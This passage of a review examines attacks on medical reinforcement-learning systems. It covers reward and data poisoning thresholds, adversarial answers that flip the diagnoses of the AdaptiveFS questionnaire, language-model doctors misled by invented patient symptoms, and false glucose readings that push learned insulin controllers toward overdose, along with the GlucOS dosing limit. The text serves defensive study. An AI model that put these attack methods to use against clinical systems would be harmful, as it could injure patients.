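Reward poisoning can fail when the learner generalises from one action to another. In a linear Markov decision process, rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of features. Suppose a learner can give a dose of 0, 5 or 10 units and assumes that the reward is a linear function of the dose. Its estimate for the middle dose is then always the average of its estimates for the other two, so no false rewards can make the middle dose look better than both. An attacker can still make the highest dose look best.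 If the true rewards are 0.6, 0.45 and 0.3, the attacker can report 0.1 and 0.2 for the lower doses and leave the highest at 0.3.

To test any linear problem, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues solve a convex quadratic program, a kind of optimisation that standard software handles efficiently. It searches for false rewards that maximise the margin $\epsilon$ in

$$Q^\dagger(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ \ge\ Q^\dagger(s,a) + \epsilon$$

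for every other action $a$ in every state that the target policy $\pi^\dagger$ reaches. $Q^\dagger$ is the action-value under the false rewards. The rewards for the target's own actions must stay the same, and the reward parameters must stay within a fixed size. The problem is attackable exactly when the largest possible margin is above zero. Otherwise it is **intrinsically robust**, and a successful attack has to cost an amount proportional to $T$, even against a standard learner with no defences.

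The paper also derives $\Delta_3$ as a special case, and its formula would make $\Delta_3$ the exact boundary between success and failure. That is hard to reconcile with the attacks that succeeded below $\Delta_3$ in 2020, so it is safer to read $\Delta_3$ as a level that guarantees success.

The experiments used three nonlinear simulated tasks. A separate network learned features that made each task approximately linear. These features differed from run to run, so the program classed some versions of the same task as vulnerable and others as robust. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues collected 100 versions of each kind and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes, trying to make the Half-Cheetah robot run backwards, a car climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum stay at 90 degrees.

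| Task | Vulnerable: victim learned the target | Robust: victim did not learn the target |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The test predicted most outcomes correctly, but up to 12 percent of the attacks on versions labeled "robust" still succeeded, meaning that the victim learned to imitate the attacker's policy. The paper does not report how much true return the victims lost. Since the same task can receive either label, robustness depends on the learned features as much as on the task. The paper offers no guarantee for the original, non-linear environment.

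An attacker can corrupt the learner's actions during training as well as its rewards. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* that replacing those actions can teach the learner a policy the attacker chose, while the total amount of manipulation grows more slowly than the training time.

### Learning from stored records

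In medicine, there is usually no live learner to attack. Testing doubtful treatments on patients is unacceptable outside a formal trial, so researchers use **offline reinforcement learning**, which learns from records of past treatment. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reviews 50 such healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026. Three tested their policy in a prospective human trial, two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied entirely on historical data.

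As with insulin controllers, the rewards in these studies often come from the same measurements as the observations. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes studies of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that base the reward on the SOFA score, a rating of organ failure. Another design feeds the current observations to a model that predicts the patient's risk of death, and penalises a rise in that risk from one step to the next.

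When the reward is the fall in risk, as in Xie's diabetes simulator, one false measurement distorts two neighbouring rewards in opposite directions. A falsely alarming measurement makes the treatment before it look harmful and the one after it look helpful, even if the errors cancel in the total reward. It also misleads the learner about the patient's condition at the time of the second treatment.

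Statisticians have studied a milder version of this problem, in which errors are random rather than chosen by an attacker. Their methods often learn treatment rules by working backwards from the last stage, using its estimated outcome as the target for the stage before. *Measurement error and precision medicine* (2019) finds that errors in patient data bias these estimated outcomes, even when the estimated treatment effects are correct. *Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Replicated Observations Available for Error-prone Covariates* (Liu and He, 2024) proposes a correction based on repeated measurements and applies it to data from a depression trial.

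How far corruption spreads also depends on when it happens. If a bedside monitor misreads during treatment, the doctor may act differently, which changes the rest of that patient's record. Someone who edits the archive later changes only the entries they touch. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts whole corrupted episodes in the first case and single corrupted steps in the second.

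### How much return do corrupted records cost?

The measurements come from simulated robots, mostly with corruption added to the archive. In *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) corrupted one part of the records at a time. They added random noise of up to one standard deviation to 30 percent of the data and trained a policy on it. The policy then kept learning from new experience, with half of the new episodes also corrupted in storage.

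The table averages their scores over three robots, scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) is a common offline method that avoids estimating the value of actions missing from the data. RPEX, the paper's method, starts from a more robust version of IQL and avoids rarely chosen actions that look poor.

| Corrupted part | IQL, stored data only | IQL, after further learning | RPEX, after further learning |
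|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 35.3 | 24.9 | 42.0 |
| Action | 67.0 | 83.4 | 103.1 |
| Reward | 58.1 | 77.5 | 91.6 |
| Next state | 17.6 | 15.4 | 63.9 |

Noise in the rewards did much less harm to IQL than noise in the observations or next states. Further learning offset some of the damage from corrupted rewards and actions, but IQL's score fell when the new observations or next states were corrupted. These scores are weak evidence about deliberate reward poisoning, because random noise partly averages out over many records, while an attacker can shift every reward in the direction that helps the attack. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that changes only the stored rewards, making the best strategies in the data look poor.

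In *ADG*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared random with adversarial noise. For the adversarial noise, they used PGD to find changes that lowered an already trained network's value estimates. They corrupted 30 percent of the data, either in the states alone or in the states, actions and rewards together, and averaged the scores over 12 datasets from robot tasks. Besides IQL, the table includes conservative Q-learning (CQL), which gives low values to actions that are rare in the data, and the decision transformer, which predicts the next action from a sequence of earlier steps.

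| Learner | States, random | States, adversarial | All three, random | All three, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 10.6 | 12.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| IQL | 24.9 | 32.2 | 19.0 | 33.6 |
| Robust IQL | 24.7 | 31.1 | 22.9 | 27.5 |
| Decision transformer | 45.0 | 46.2 | 32.7 | 47.8 |
| Robust decision transformer | 51.9 | 51.3 | 51.8 | 41.7 |

In seven of the ten comparisons, the adversarial noise did less harm than random noise. One plausible reason is that the attacker aimed to lower another network's value estimate for a record, which does not necessarily make the new policy worse.

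A targeted attack can do far more damage than random noise. The attack in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025) makes the largest changes to the records that the learner predicts worst, because these have the most influence on training. On Walker2d, a CQL policy trained on clean data earned 3,718. Random noise reduced this to 3,152, and the targeted attack to 681. IQL lost at most a third of its return, falling from 1,779 to 1,197. The paper does not define the settings behind each figure, so it is unclear how large a change to the data each loss required.

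Liu, Yang and colleagues found that learners did not recover their original performance even after they removed exactly the records they had corrupted, especially when the dataset was small. The decision transformers failed because they need unbroken sequences, and deletion left gaps. Repairing the records worked better. The *ADG* method trains one network to detect corrupted entries and a second, using the entries that seem clean, to reconstruct the corrupted ones. With random noise in all three parts, ADG raised IQL's average score from 19.0 to 34.0 and the decision transformer's from 32.7 to 41.0. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025) instead improved IQL and its robust version by favouring parameters that can shift slightly without changing the training loss much.

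Liu, Cullen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the expected return, called a certificate. They add noise during training to limit how much any small group of records can influence the policy. In Freeway, the certified return falls by no more than half if an attacker corrupts up to 7.17 percent of the episodes, or about 70 of 976. In Breakout, the limit is 2.05 percent. The best earlier method could certify only about 0.008 percent in either game. Even without an attack, the noise reduces a DQN's score from 20.1 to between 16.0 and 16.9 in Freeway, and from 385 to between 268 and 367 in Breakout.

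### What remains unmeasured for clinical records

None of these experiments trained a treatment policy on deliberately corrupted patient records and measured the return it then earned. The closest clinical result is an attack on a model that makes a single prediction. In *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) poisoned less than 5 percent of the data from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. On average, 97 percent of their attempts to change the model's prediction of whether a patient would die then succeeded. Some sepsis studies compute their reward from such a prediction, so a poisoned model could in principle corrupt a treatment policy, but the experiment did not test this.

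The robot results do not transfer directly to clinical data, because the experiments add separate noise to each part of a record. A wrong laboratory value would corrupt the observation, the previous step's outcome and the reward together and consistently, and might be harder to detect. Robot studies can also run the finished policy in a clean simulator, whereas most clinical studies evaluate a policy on historical records, which may contain the same errors it learned from. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, which trained a steroid-dosing policy with CQL, acknowledges that the method cannot remove measurement error from the data.

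Simulators built from patient data would allow a first test. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, built one for sepsis from MIMIC-III, with a reward based on the SOFA score. They compare five medical benchmarks on features such as irregular treatment times and safety over a whole episode, but not on corrupted data. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, offer a smaller simulator with a finite table of states and actions. A researcher could use it to compute the gaps between treatments and then use those gaps to compute the poisoning thresholds. The results would describe only the simulator, and Choudhary and colleagues warn against using it to guide medical practice.

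## What has been shown for medical questionnaires that choose their own questions?

Researchers have attacked one kind of trained medical policy, a questionnaire that uses each answer to choose the next question. A false answer could distort the final diagnosis or make the system ask the wrong questions. Researchers have measured only the first kind of harm in these attacks.

### How AdaptiveFS chooses a question

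Shaham, Zahavy and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Ask Medical Questions using Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called AdaptiveFS to predict from a few survey answers whether a person will die within four years. They used records from the National Health Interview Survey, a yearly US government survey, for about 269,000 adults interviewed from 2002 to 2011. Fewer than 5 percent of these adults died within four years. The system can choose from about 50 survey fields, which the researchers selected because an ordinary prediction model relied on them most. Most are yes-or-no fields, such as whether the person has ever had cancer, and a few are numbers, such as body mass index (BMI) or days spent in bed.

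The state consists of 100 numbers. Fifty hold the answers, with zeros for questions not yet asked, and the other 50 record which questions the system has asked. The system starts with the person's age, sex and race. A DQN chooses one of the remaining questions or stops. When it stops or runs out of questions, a second network called the **guesser** estimates the probability of death from the answers.

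The final reward is the probability that the guesser gave to the true outcome. For example, when the guesser puts the risk of death at 0.76, the reward is 0.76 if the person died and 0.24 if they survived. Asking a question also adds a random reward between 0 and 0.1, whatever the answer. Since the DQN's reward depends on the guesser, Shaham and colleagues alternated between training the two networks, 1,000 episodes at a time.

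With ten fields per person, the system reached an AUC of 0.865. This means that if we pick one person who died and one who survived at random, the system predicts a higher risk for the one who died 86.5 percent of the time.

Two of the test cases show how an answer changes the questions that follow. The patients were 21 and 26 years old, of the same sex and race, and neither had received care at home from a health professional. The system then asked whether they were limited in any way. The 21-year-old was, and was next asked about liver disease, while the 26-year-old was not, and was asked about difficulty walking. An attacker who falsified this second answer could therefore have changed the third question. After seven questions, the guesser estimated their risks at 0.339 and 0.169. The system predicted survival for both, but the 21-year-old died within four years.

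Asking a different question does not necessarily make the prediction worse. In another test, Shaham and colleagues revealed one randomly chosen field at the start of each questionnaire, and the AUC fell only from 0.865 to 0.862. The system can evidently handle a true answer it did not ask for, but they did not test false answers.

### Six attacks on the diagnosis

Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, trained AdaptiveFS on survey data from 2005 to 2009 and attacked it on data from 2010 and 2011. The system asked at most eight questions, and 4.2 on average without an attack. It predicted the outcome correctly for 89 percent of people. Liu randomly selected 1,000 of these correct cases and used full knowledge of the model to try to reverse the predictions.

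The six attacks were FGSM, PGD, the basic iterative method (BIM), DeepFool, the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) and AutoAttack. BIM repeats FGSM in small steps. DeepFool looks for the smallest change to the input that changes the prediction. C&W balances the size of the change against how strongly the network's output favors the wrong answer. AutoAttack combines several attacks. Liu's main text lists four components for it, but an appendix lists FGSM, PGD and C&W instead, so it is unclear which version produced the results.

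Liu scaled every field to between −1 and 1 and tested seven budgets: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.5 and 2. A program checked the altered answers against 247 medical rules and adjusted any that broke a rule.

| Attack | Average success | Lowest | Highest | Seconds per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 33.1% | 18.4% | 57.4% | 0.06 |
| BIM | 40.2% | 21.8% | 66.6% | 0.33 |
| PGD | 44.6% | 23.2% | 71.8% | 0.88 |
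| DeepFool | 48.8% | 27.9% | 79.1% | 2.8 |
| C&W | 53.9% | 27.8% | 85.2% | 18 |
| AutoAttack | 64.7% | 36.5% | 91.1% | 47 |

The averages depend heavily on which budgets are chosen, because a budget of 2 counts as much as a budget of 0.1. The lowest figures, which come from the smallest budget, are more informative about subtle attacks.

### Do the attacks disturb the whole episode?

Liu argues that attacks can affect "the reward computation process throughout the episode" and lead the system to ask worse questions and miss important symptoms. The experiment doesn't test this, because the attack keeps the list of asked questions fixed and searches for altered answers that mislead the guesser. The search doesn't use the DQN, which chooses the questions. An attack counts as a success if the final diagnosis changes. Liu reports neither the return under attack nor the questions asked, and gives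 the average number of questions only for unaltered answers.

The claim about rewards also conflicts with how the system works. In Liu's version, each question earns a small random reward that averages zero and does not depend on the answer. A false answer can therefore change the final reward and the number of questions, but not the reward for any one question. After training, nobody could compute the final reward until the outcome is known four years later. If false answers lead to worse questions, they must do so through the action route.

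The attacks do imply a lower return. Liu's final reward includes 1 for a correct diagnosis and −1 for a wrong one, so the 1,000 correctly classified cases averaged 1 before the attack. At its lowest success rate, AutoAttack reversed 36.52 percent of them, which gives an average of

$$0.6348 \times 1 + 0.3652 \times (-1) \approx 0.27.$$

If the attacker left the system's existing mistakes alone, the same success rate would lower the average over the whole test population, including the 11 percent the system already got wrong, from 0.78 to about 0.13. The final reward also includes the guesser's confidence in the true outcome, but Liu gives no figures for this confidence under attack.

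This loss does not come from choosing questions. If the same questions appeared in a fixed order on a paper form and the same guesser received the answers, the same false answers would reverse the same diagnoses, and the average would also fall to 0.27.

Liu's claim would fit some other questionnaires better. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Active Feature Acquisition*, describe a broader family of systems that choose which information to collect. In one design, each question earns a reward equal to the resulting drop in uncertainty about the diagnosis:

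$$r = H(y \mid x_o) - H(y \mid x_o, x_i).$$

Here $y$ is the diagnosis, $x_o$ is the set of answers so far, $x_i$ is the new answer, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the system assigns equal probability to two diagnoses, the entropy is 1 bit. If an answer raises the probability of one of them to 90 percent, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits and the reward for the question is 0.53. The reward is the same if the answer is false and the system assigns 90 percent to the wrong diagnosis. A false answer could therefore raise the rewards during the questionnaire while lowering the final one. Li and colleagues made such systems more robust to unfamiliar cases, such as patients with an unknown disease, but did not test deliberate attacks.

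### Which false answers could a patient actually give?

On Liu's scale, "no" is −1 and "yes" is 1. A budget of 0.1 allows an attacker to change "no" to −0.9, which is not an answer anyone can give. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for a detector of fraudulent websites, where no real web page corresponds to a value of 0.5 in a yes-or-no field. Liu does not mention rounding such values to the nearest real answer. If the program had rounded them, a budget of 0.1 could not have changed any yes-or-no field, but it could still have changed a person's age by about three years or their BMI by 1.5.

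The reported size of the changes suggests that many altered values were not valid answers. Changing a "no" to a "yes" moves one field by 2, so any change that includes such a reversal has an L2 norm of at least 2. AutoAttack's changes had an average norm of 0.892. If that average covers every attempt, at most 45 percent of the altered records can contain a reversed yes-or-no answer, but 64.7 percent of the attacks succeeded. The remaining successes must have come from changes to numerical fields or from values between "yes" and "no".

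A budget of 2 has the opposite problem, because it lets the attacker replace any answer with any other. Liu acknowledges that doctors would notice changes this large, such as a 20-year-old recorded as 60, but includes them as a worst case.

Even a realistic false answer does not necessarily expose a flaw in the model. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on data in tables. It points out that changing a loan applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one field but may be a good reason to reject the loan. Similarly, if a record falsely reports a heart attack, a competent doctor would also predict a higher risk of death. The patient still gets a wrong prediction, but a more robust network would not necessarily prevent it.

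The 247 rules are meant to keep the altered records medically plausible. One requires a pregnant patient to be a woman aged 15 to 50, and another states that a patient with diabetes should have raised glucose. But the 50 fields include neither glucose nor blood pressure, so some of the rules could never have applied. The blood pressure rule also sets an upper limit of 140 for people under 60, but Liu elsewhere gives a change from 120 to 144 as medically plausible without mentioning age.

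Liu reports a 97.6 percent success rate in generating plausible records, meaning that 41 of the 42 combinations of attack and budget passed an initial check that values were within physiological limits. Only 35 combinations preserved the expected correlations between fields, and 40 satisfied all the rules after automatic correction. Because these figures count combinations, they don't give the share of individual records that were plausible.

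Ben-Tov and colleagues instead count an attack as successful only if the altered record both fools the model and satisfies the rules. They also check whether the rules reject impossible records and accept real ones. A limit of 140 on blood pressure would reject many real records, since many people under 60 have higher readings. Their results still support Liu's broader conclusion that plausibility rules don't stop attacks. Using rules that an earlier study had learned from data, they raised the success rate of attacks that followed the rules from at most 60 percent in that study to 87.6 percent.

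### Mostly false alarms

AdaptiveFS was 89 percent accurate. Only 4.5 percent of the people in the data died, so a program that predicted survival for everyone would be 95.5 percent accurate. That program would be useless, whereas AdaptiveFS can distinguish higher from lower risks, as its AUC of 0.86 shows. Its extra mistakes are mainly false alarms. Half the episodes in Shaham and colleagues' training method use people who died, which makes the system more likely to predict death.

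Because of the imbalance, people who died would make up only about 5 percent of the system's correct predictions even if it had correctly predicted every death. A random sample of 1,000 correct cases would contain about 51 of them at most. When AutoAttack reversed 365 diagnoses with the smallest budget, at least 314 of those reversals must therefore have turned a correct prediction of survival into a false alarm.

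Liu warns that attacks could delay treatment by hiding a serious risk. The experiment provides very little evidence about this, because so few cases involved someone who died and Liu does not report the results for those cases separately.

All six attacks also require the model's parameters, which Liu acknowledges outsiders would rarely have. A patient can lie about smoking without those parameters, but can't compute which lie would work best. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often ordinary false answers would change the diagnosis.

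### False answers to language-model doctors

The closest evidence on whether false answers lead to worse questions comes from language models. *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) had five models question a simulated patient for up to 20 turns and then give a diagnosis. Another language model played the patient, and its script could include inventing symptoms or withholding facts. Each of the 85 cases had 8 to 16 key facts, and the study recorded the share that came out during the conversation.

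Invented symptoms lowered the average accuracy by 22.4 percentage points, from 78.8 to 56.5 percent, but the share of key facts the model uncovered fell by only 6 points. When the patient withheld facts instead, that share fell by about 8 points and accuracy by 9.9. Luo and colleagues conclude that false symptoms lower accuracy mainly by corrupting the model's reasoning, not by preventing it from gathering information. If the same is true of AdaptiveFS, worse questions would account for only a small part of the loss.

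One of their cases suggests that the choice of questions can still decide the diagnosis. The patient had a dangerous reaction to an antipsychotic drug but invented a headache and a stiff neck, which pointed to meningitis. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about medication, learned about the drug and made the right diagnosis, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 never asked about medication. The share of key facts is a poor measure of such a mistake, because it counts the drug as one fact among many. It is unclear whether the false symptoms caused the omission, since Luo and colleagues do not report whether the two models asked about medication when the same patient was honest.

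That comparison matters because models ask poor questions even without an attack. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) tested 15 language models on 1,387 medical exam questions. Their accuracy fell by 13 to 39 points when they had to question a patient for the facts instead of reading them all at once.

Better questions do not always improve the diagnosis. *ResidencyRL* (2026) trained a medical dialogue system with reinforcement learning. After training, its score for asking about the patient's social and lifestyle history rose from 1.57 to 2.67 in scenarios designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. In the paper's clinical evaluation, the score for diagnosis and management hardly changed, from 90.4 to 90.7 percent. A test of Liu's claim would have to measure the questions and the diagnosis separately.

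### Separating bad questions from bad diagnoses

AdaptiveFS is well suited to such a test because it uses two networks, and a researcher can give false answers to one network but not the other. The survey records also contain each person's answers to all 50 fields, so if an attack makes the system ask a question it would not otherwise have asked, the researcher can look up the true answer.

The experiment would need four runs for each person:

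| Run | Answers given to the DQN | Answers given to the guesser | Harm it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | None |
| 2 | True | False | Misled diagnosis |
| 3 | False | True | Worse questions |
| 4 | False | False | Both together |

Run 3 tests Liu's claim about questions. The DQN chooses its questions based on false answers, but the guesser receives the true answers to whatever it asks. If the return is as high as in run 1, the new questions were as useful as the old ones. If it is lower, the attack has done harm through the choice of questions. Run 4 measures how much the attack lowers the reward when it can affect both the questions and the diagnosis. If the average final reward were 0.78 in run 1, 0.40 in run 2 and 0.25 in run 4, influencing the questions as well as the diagnosis would have lowered the reward by a further 0.15.

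The attacker should aim to lower the return and should choose only answers that a person could give. For yes-or-no fields, a program can find the exact worst case by trying every choice of answers to falsify. With at most eight questions and at most two lies, there are 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 choices. Trying them all for the 60,611 people in Liu's test data would take about 2.2 million short questionnaires per run, which is feasible with networks this small. Numerical fields would need a short list of plausible false values. Comparing the attack with the same number of randomly chosen lies would show how much of the harm required a deliberate attack.

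The researcher would have to switch off the random question choices in Liu's settings so that only the false answers could change the sequence. A loss in run 3 could occur because the questions were uninformative or because that combination of questions was rare in the guesser's training. Repeating the run with a guesser trained on randomly chosen sets of questions would help to distinguish these explanations.

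The researcher should report the number of questions as well as the return, because an attack could make the questionnaire much longer without lowering the return. In Shaham and colleagues' original version, a pointless extra question earns an average reward of 0.05, and with their discount factor of 0.95, the delay reduces the return by at most 0.05. The researcher should also report accuracy separately for people who died and people who survived, because the survivors would otherwise dominate the average.

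## What happens when false readings reach a policy that doses treatment?

An insulin controller changes the patient's condition while it runs. A glucose sensor sends a reading, the controller sets a dose, the dose lowers the patient's glucose, and the next reading reflects the change. Engineers call this a closed loop. False answers to a questionnaire, by contrast, can ruin its prediction but don't make the person more ill during the questionnaire.

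People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin. An automated delivery system supplies it using a glucose monitor under the skin, a control algorithm and a pump. *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Niu and Lam, 2025) reviews 76 studies of how such systems can be attacked and defended. The monitor typically sends a reading every five minutes, and most products still rely on the user to request insulin for meals. Reinforcement learning has so far been used only in research on these systems, so the attacks described here concern prototypes.

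Glucose should stay between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) at least 70 percent of the time. High levels damage blood vessels over years, but low levels, or hypoglycaemia, can cause seizures or death within hours, so a false reading that triggers too much insulin is the more urgent danger.

### Insulin keeps acting after the error ends

Injected insulin can take up to six hours to absorb fully and cannot be removed, as Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) point out in *GlucOS*, a paper on a dosing system with built-in safeguards. The remedy for an overdose is to eat sugar.

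Suppose a patient's glucose would otherwise hold steady at 140 mg/dL. Each extra dose of insulin lowers it by 5 mg/dL an hour for six hours, or 30 in all. The sensor reads far too high for three hours, and the controller gives one extra dose at the start of each hour.

| Hour | Sensor | Extra doses still acting | True glucose at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False | 1 | 135 |
| 2 | False | 2 | 125 |
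| 3 | False | 3 | 110 |
| 4 | Accurate | 3 | 95 |
| 5 | Accurate | 3 | 80 |
| 6 | Accurate | 3 | 65 |
| 7 | Accurate | 2 | 55 |
| 8 | Accurate | 1 | 50 |

When the sensor recovers, the patient's glucose is a healthy 110, but two thirds of the fall is still to come, and the level drops below 70 three hours later. A real controller would reduce the drop by cutting the background insulin as the level fell, but that cut also takes hours to have its full effect.

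Xie's sample reward function, described earlier, gives 1 for a level in range and −2 for a level below 70. Applied to the true level once an hour, it gives a return of 8 without the attack and −1 with it. Each of the three hours under attack still earns the full reward, so a test that ended when the attack did would show no loss.

The delay can cause trouble even with an accurate sensor. An hour after the first dose, the reading has hardly moved, and a controller that uses only the reading will dose again. Controllers therefore keep track of the insulin that is still active. A glucose level alone is an incomplete state, since 110 with three doses still acting is much worse than 110 with none.

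### RL4BG with a failing sensor

*Security Analysis of RL-Based Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Chang, Krish and Rahmati, 2024) is the most direct test of a learned insulin policy. It studies RL4BG, a prominent controller trained by deep reinforcement learning on simulated patients. The paper models two kinds of sensor malfunction, either of which could be a natural fault or an attack. "Denial-of-service" is a worst-case sensor failure, while "subtle manipulations" are smaller errors that last longer and are harder to notice.

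Niu and Lam report that a false sensor reading of 400 mg/dL, the maximum, led to hypoglycaemic failure in over 40 percent of cases within a few hours. Subtle changes of about 1 mg/dL in either direction caused severe harm over time. Both attacks harmed the simulated patient over a sequence of doses, so the results are better evidence about whole episodes than most medical attack studies provide. However, they are not measurements of return, and Niu and Lam's summary does not define "failure" or give the length of the subtle attack.

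With a working sensor, an overdose partly corrects itself, because the next readings fall and the controller gives less. If the sensor keeps reporting 400 mg/dL, the controller doesn't cut back, which explains the result at that reading. A conventional controller would also overdose this patient. Without running the same test on one, the 40 percent figure isn't evidence that learned policies are any worse.

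The result at 1 mg/dL is more surprising. Venugopalan and colleagues allow for ordinary sensor errors of up to 10 percent, which is 15 mg/dL at a glucose level of 150. If every reading were off by 1 mg/dL, a controller that doses in proportion to the distance from a target would settle about 1 mg/dL from that target. Severe harm from such a small error therefore suggests that the network greatly amplifies it. Ordinary errors are larger but partly cancel out, like the random noise discussed earlier.

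The two conditions also require different amounts of knowledge about the policy. Niu and Lam say the attack needs the policy's parameters or an estimate of them. That makes sense for choosing tiny changes, but reporting the highest possible reading requires no such knowledge, and a broken sensor might do it by accident.

Chang and colleagues concluded in 2024 that artificial pancreas controllers based on reinforcement learning (RL) "may be vulnerable" to abnormal readings. Their update, *On the Security of RL–Based Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2026), states that they are vulnerable and calls for training that prepares them for attacks.

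Other attacks on glucose software have been tested only on single outputs. Niu and Lam describe work by Kashyap and colleagues in which random changes to the input of a glucose-predicting network moved its prediction by 10 to 20 mg/dL. A targeted attack could find, in as little as 60 milliseconds, a small change that made the network predict high glucose. Neither result shows how much harm such errors would do over a whole night.

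### Limiting how far the controller can go

Insulin pumps have fixed limits on the size and rate of doses, and some systems stop delivery when glucose falls below a threshold. Niu and Lam consider these limits too crude. A dose that is safe for most people can harm a particular patient at a particular time, and a false reading can prevent the low-glucose shutoff.

The limit in GlucOS moves with the patient's apparent needs. Venugopalan and colleagues start from the observation that all correct dosing methods deliver about the same total insulin over a long enough period, because that total depends mostly on what the patient eats. A predictive model can give better results by dosing before glucose rises, but it should only be shifting insulin forward in time. GlucOS therefore runs two controllers side by side:

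1. Each new reading goes to the predictive model, which may be any algorithm, and to a simple "reactive" controller that responds only to measured glucose and past doses.
2. Each proposes a rate of insulin delivery for the next 30 minutes.
3. The program adds up how much more insulin the predictive model has given than the reactive one would have over the past three hours.
4. If the difference is within the allowance, the pump follows the predictive model. Otherwise, the program trims the dose to fit.

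The allowance is three hours' worth of background insulin, the amount a person needs even without eating. If $d_i$ is each dose and $d_i^{\text{safe}}$ is what the reactive controller would have given, the upper limit is roughly

$$\sum_{\text{last 3 hours}} \big(d_i - d_i^{\text{safe}}\big) \le 3B,$$

where $B$ is the background insulin needed per hour. For someone who needs 1 unit an hour, the predictive model can get 3 units ahead. If it expected a meal that never comes, the glucose that the body produces anyway should use up the extra insulin over the next three hours. The patient's glucose may still go low in the meantime, but the limit keeps the error from growing with every reading.

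Venugopalan and colleagues tested this on 21 virtual patients in the simulator that Xie wrote. Their predictive model was a neural network designed to anticipate meals. For the attack, they multiplied its doses by ten.

| Dosing method | Average time in range |
|---|---|
| Reactive controller alone | 82.48% |
| Predictive model, no limit | 88.44% |
| Predictive model, with limit | 86.84% |
| Tenfold overdosing, no limit | 0% |
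| Tenfold overdosing, with limit | 78.22% |

Without the limit, the overdosed patients spent all their time in hypoglycaemia, which would have killed real people. With the limit, they spent on average more than the recommended 70 percent of their time in the target glucose range. A version that gave a tenth of the right dose produced similar results.

The table also shows that the limited system, which adds a predictive model to the reactive controller, increases time in range by about 4 percentage points if the model is good and reduces it by about 4 points if the model overdoses tenfold. That seems a fair trade, but time in range is an incomplete measure of it. An hour at 50 mg/dL is far more dangerous than an hour at 190, and Venugopalan and colleagues don't split the 22 percent of time out of range into low and high.

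They chose an extreme attack because it does the most harm when there is no limit on the attacker. Under a limit, a subtler attacker might do more harm by saving the whole allowance for a bad moment, such as just before the patient exercises. The experiment couldn't have tested this because the simulator can't represent how exercise changes a person's response to insulin.

### Seven people who used GlucOS

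One person, whom the paper calls Bob, has used GlucOS for his insulin since November 2023. In a week with the predictive model, his time in range was 97.2 percent, compared with 96.3 percent under the reactive controller, and his time in hypoglycaemia fell from 0.67 percent to zero. The two controllers issued the same command 33 percent of the time. The pump followed the predictive model for another 39.9 percent and, because of the limit, the reactive controller for the remaining 27.1 percent, even though nobody was attacking the system.

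By July 2025, Bob had replaced the neural network with a rule-based model. His week of data suggests the limit is practical for at least one well-controlled patient, but cannot show how well the limit withstands an attack, because nobody attacked his system.

Six students with diabetes used only the alerts in GlucOS, which fit a straight line to the last 20 minutes of readings and warn the user if glucose seems likely to go too low in the next 15. Over two months, the students' average time in hypoglycaemia fell from 2.7 to 1.6 percent, although they already had ordinary low-glucose alarms. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from the students paying more attention to their glucose because they were in a study.

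### The limit depends on the same sensor

GlucOS protects the patient from a bad dosing model, whereas Chang and colleagues gave false readings to a model that was working as intended. Venugopalan and colleagues state in the 2024 version that their design does not cover tampered sensors. False readings would affect both the reactive and predictive controllers, since they use the same readings.

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL and the target is 110. A patient whose true level is 120 needs 0.2 units. If the sensor reports 400, a simple calculation gives (400 − 110)/50 = 5.8 units, enough to lower the patient's glucose by 290. Both controllers would call for a large dose, so the difference between their doses could stay small and the limit might never apply. The reactive controller would therefore not help, though a cap on the pump's rate would slow the overdose.

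An error of 1 mg/dL would change the result of the simple calculation by only 0.02 units. If a fragile network responded to the same error with a large dose, nearly all of that dose would count against its allowance. GlucOS should therefore offer some protection against the subtle attack on RL4BG but very little against the crude one. Nobody appears to have tested GlucOS against either attack.

The same reasoning applies to attacks through food. The 2024 paper describes an attacker who serves the user carefully chosen amounts of carbohydrate to make the predictive model produce a harmful dose. This attack changes the true state, so the sensor stays accurate and the reactive controller is still a sound reference.

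GlucOS has another safeguard, which compares the patient's response to insulin with what the program expects. It stops automatic delivery unless

$$\Delta G_{\text{expected}} - \Delta G_{\text{observed}} \le 30 \text{ mg/dL},$$

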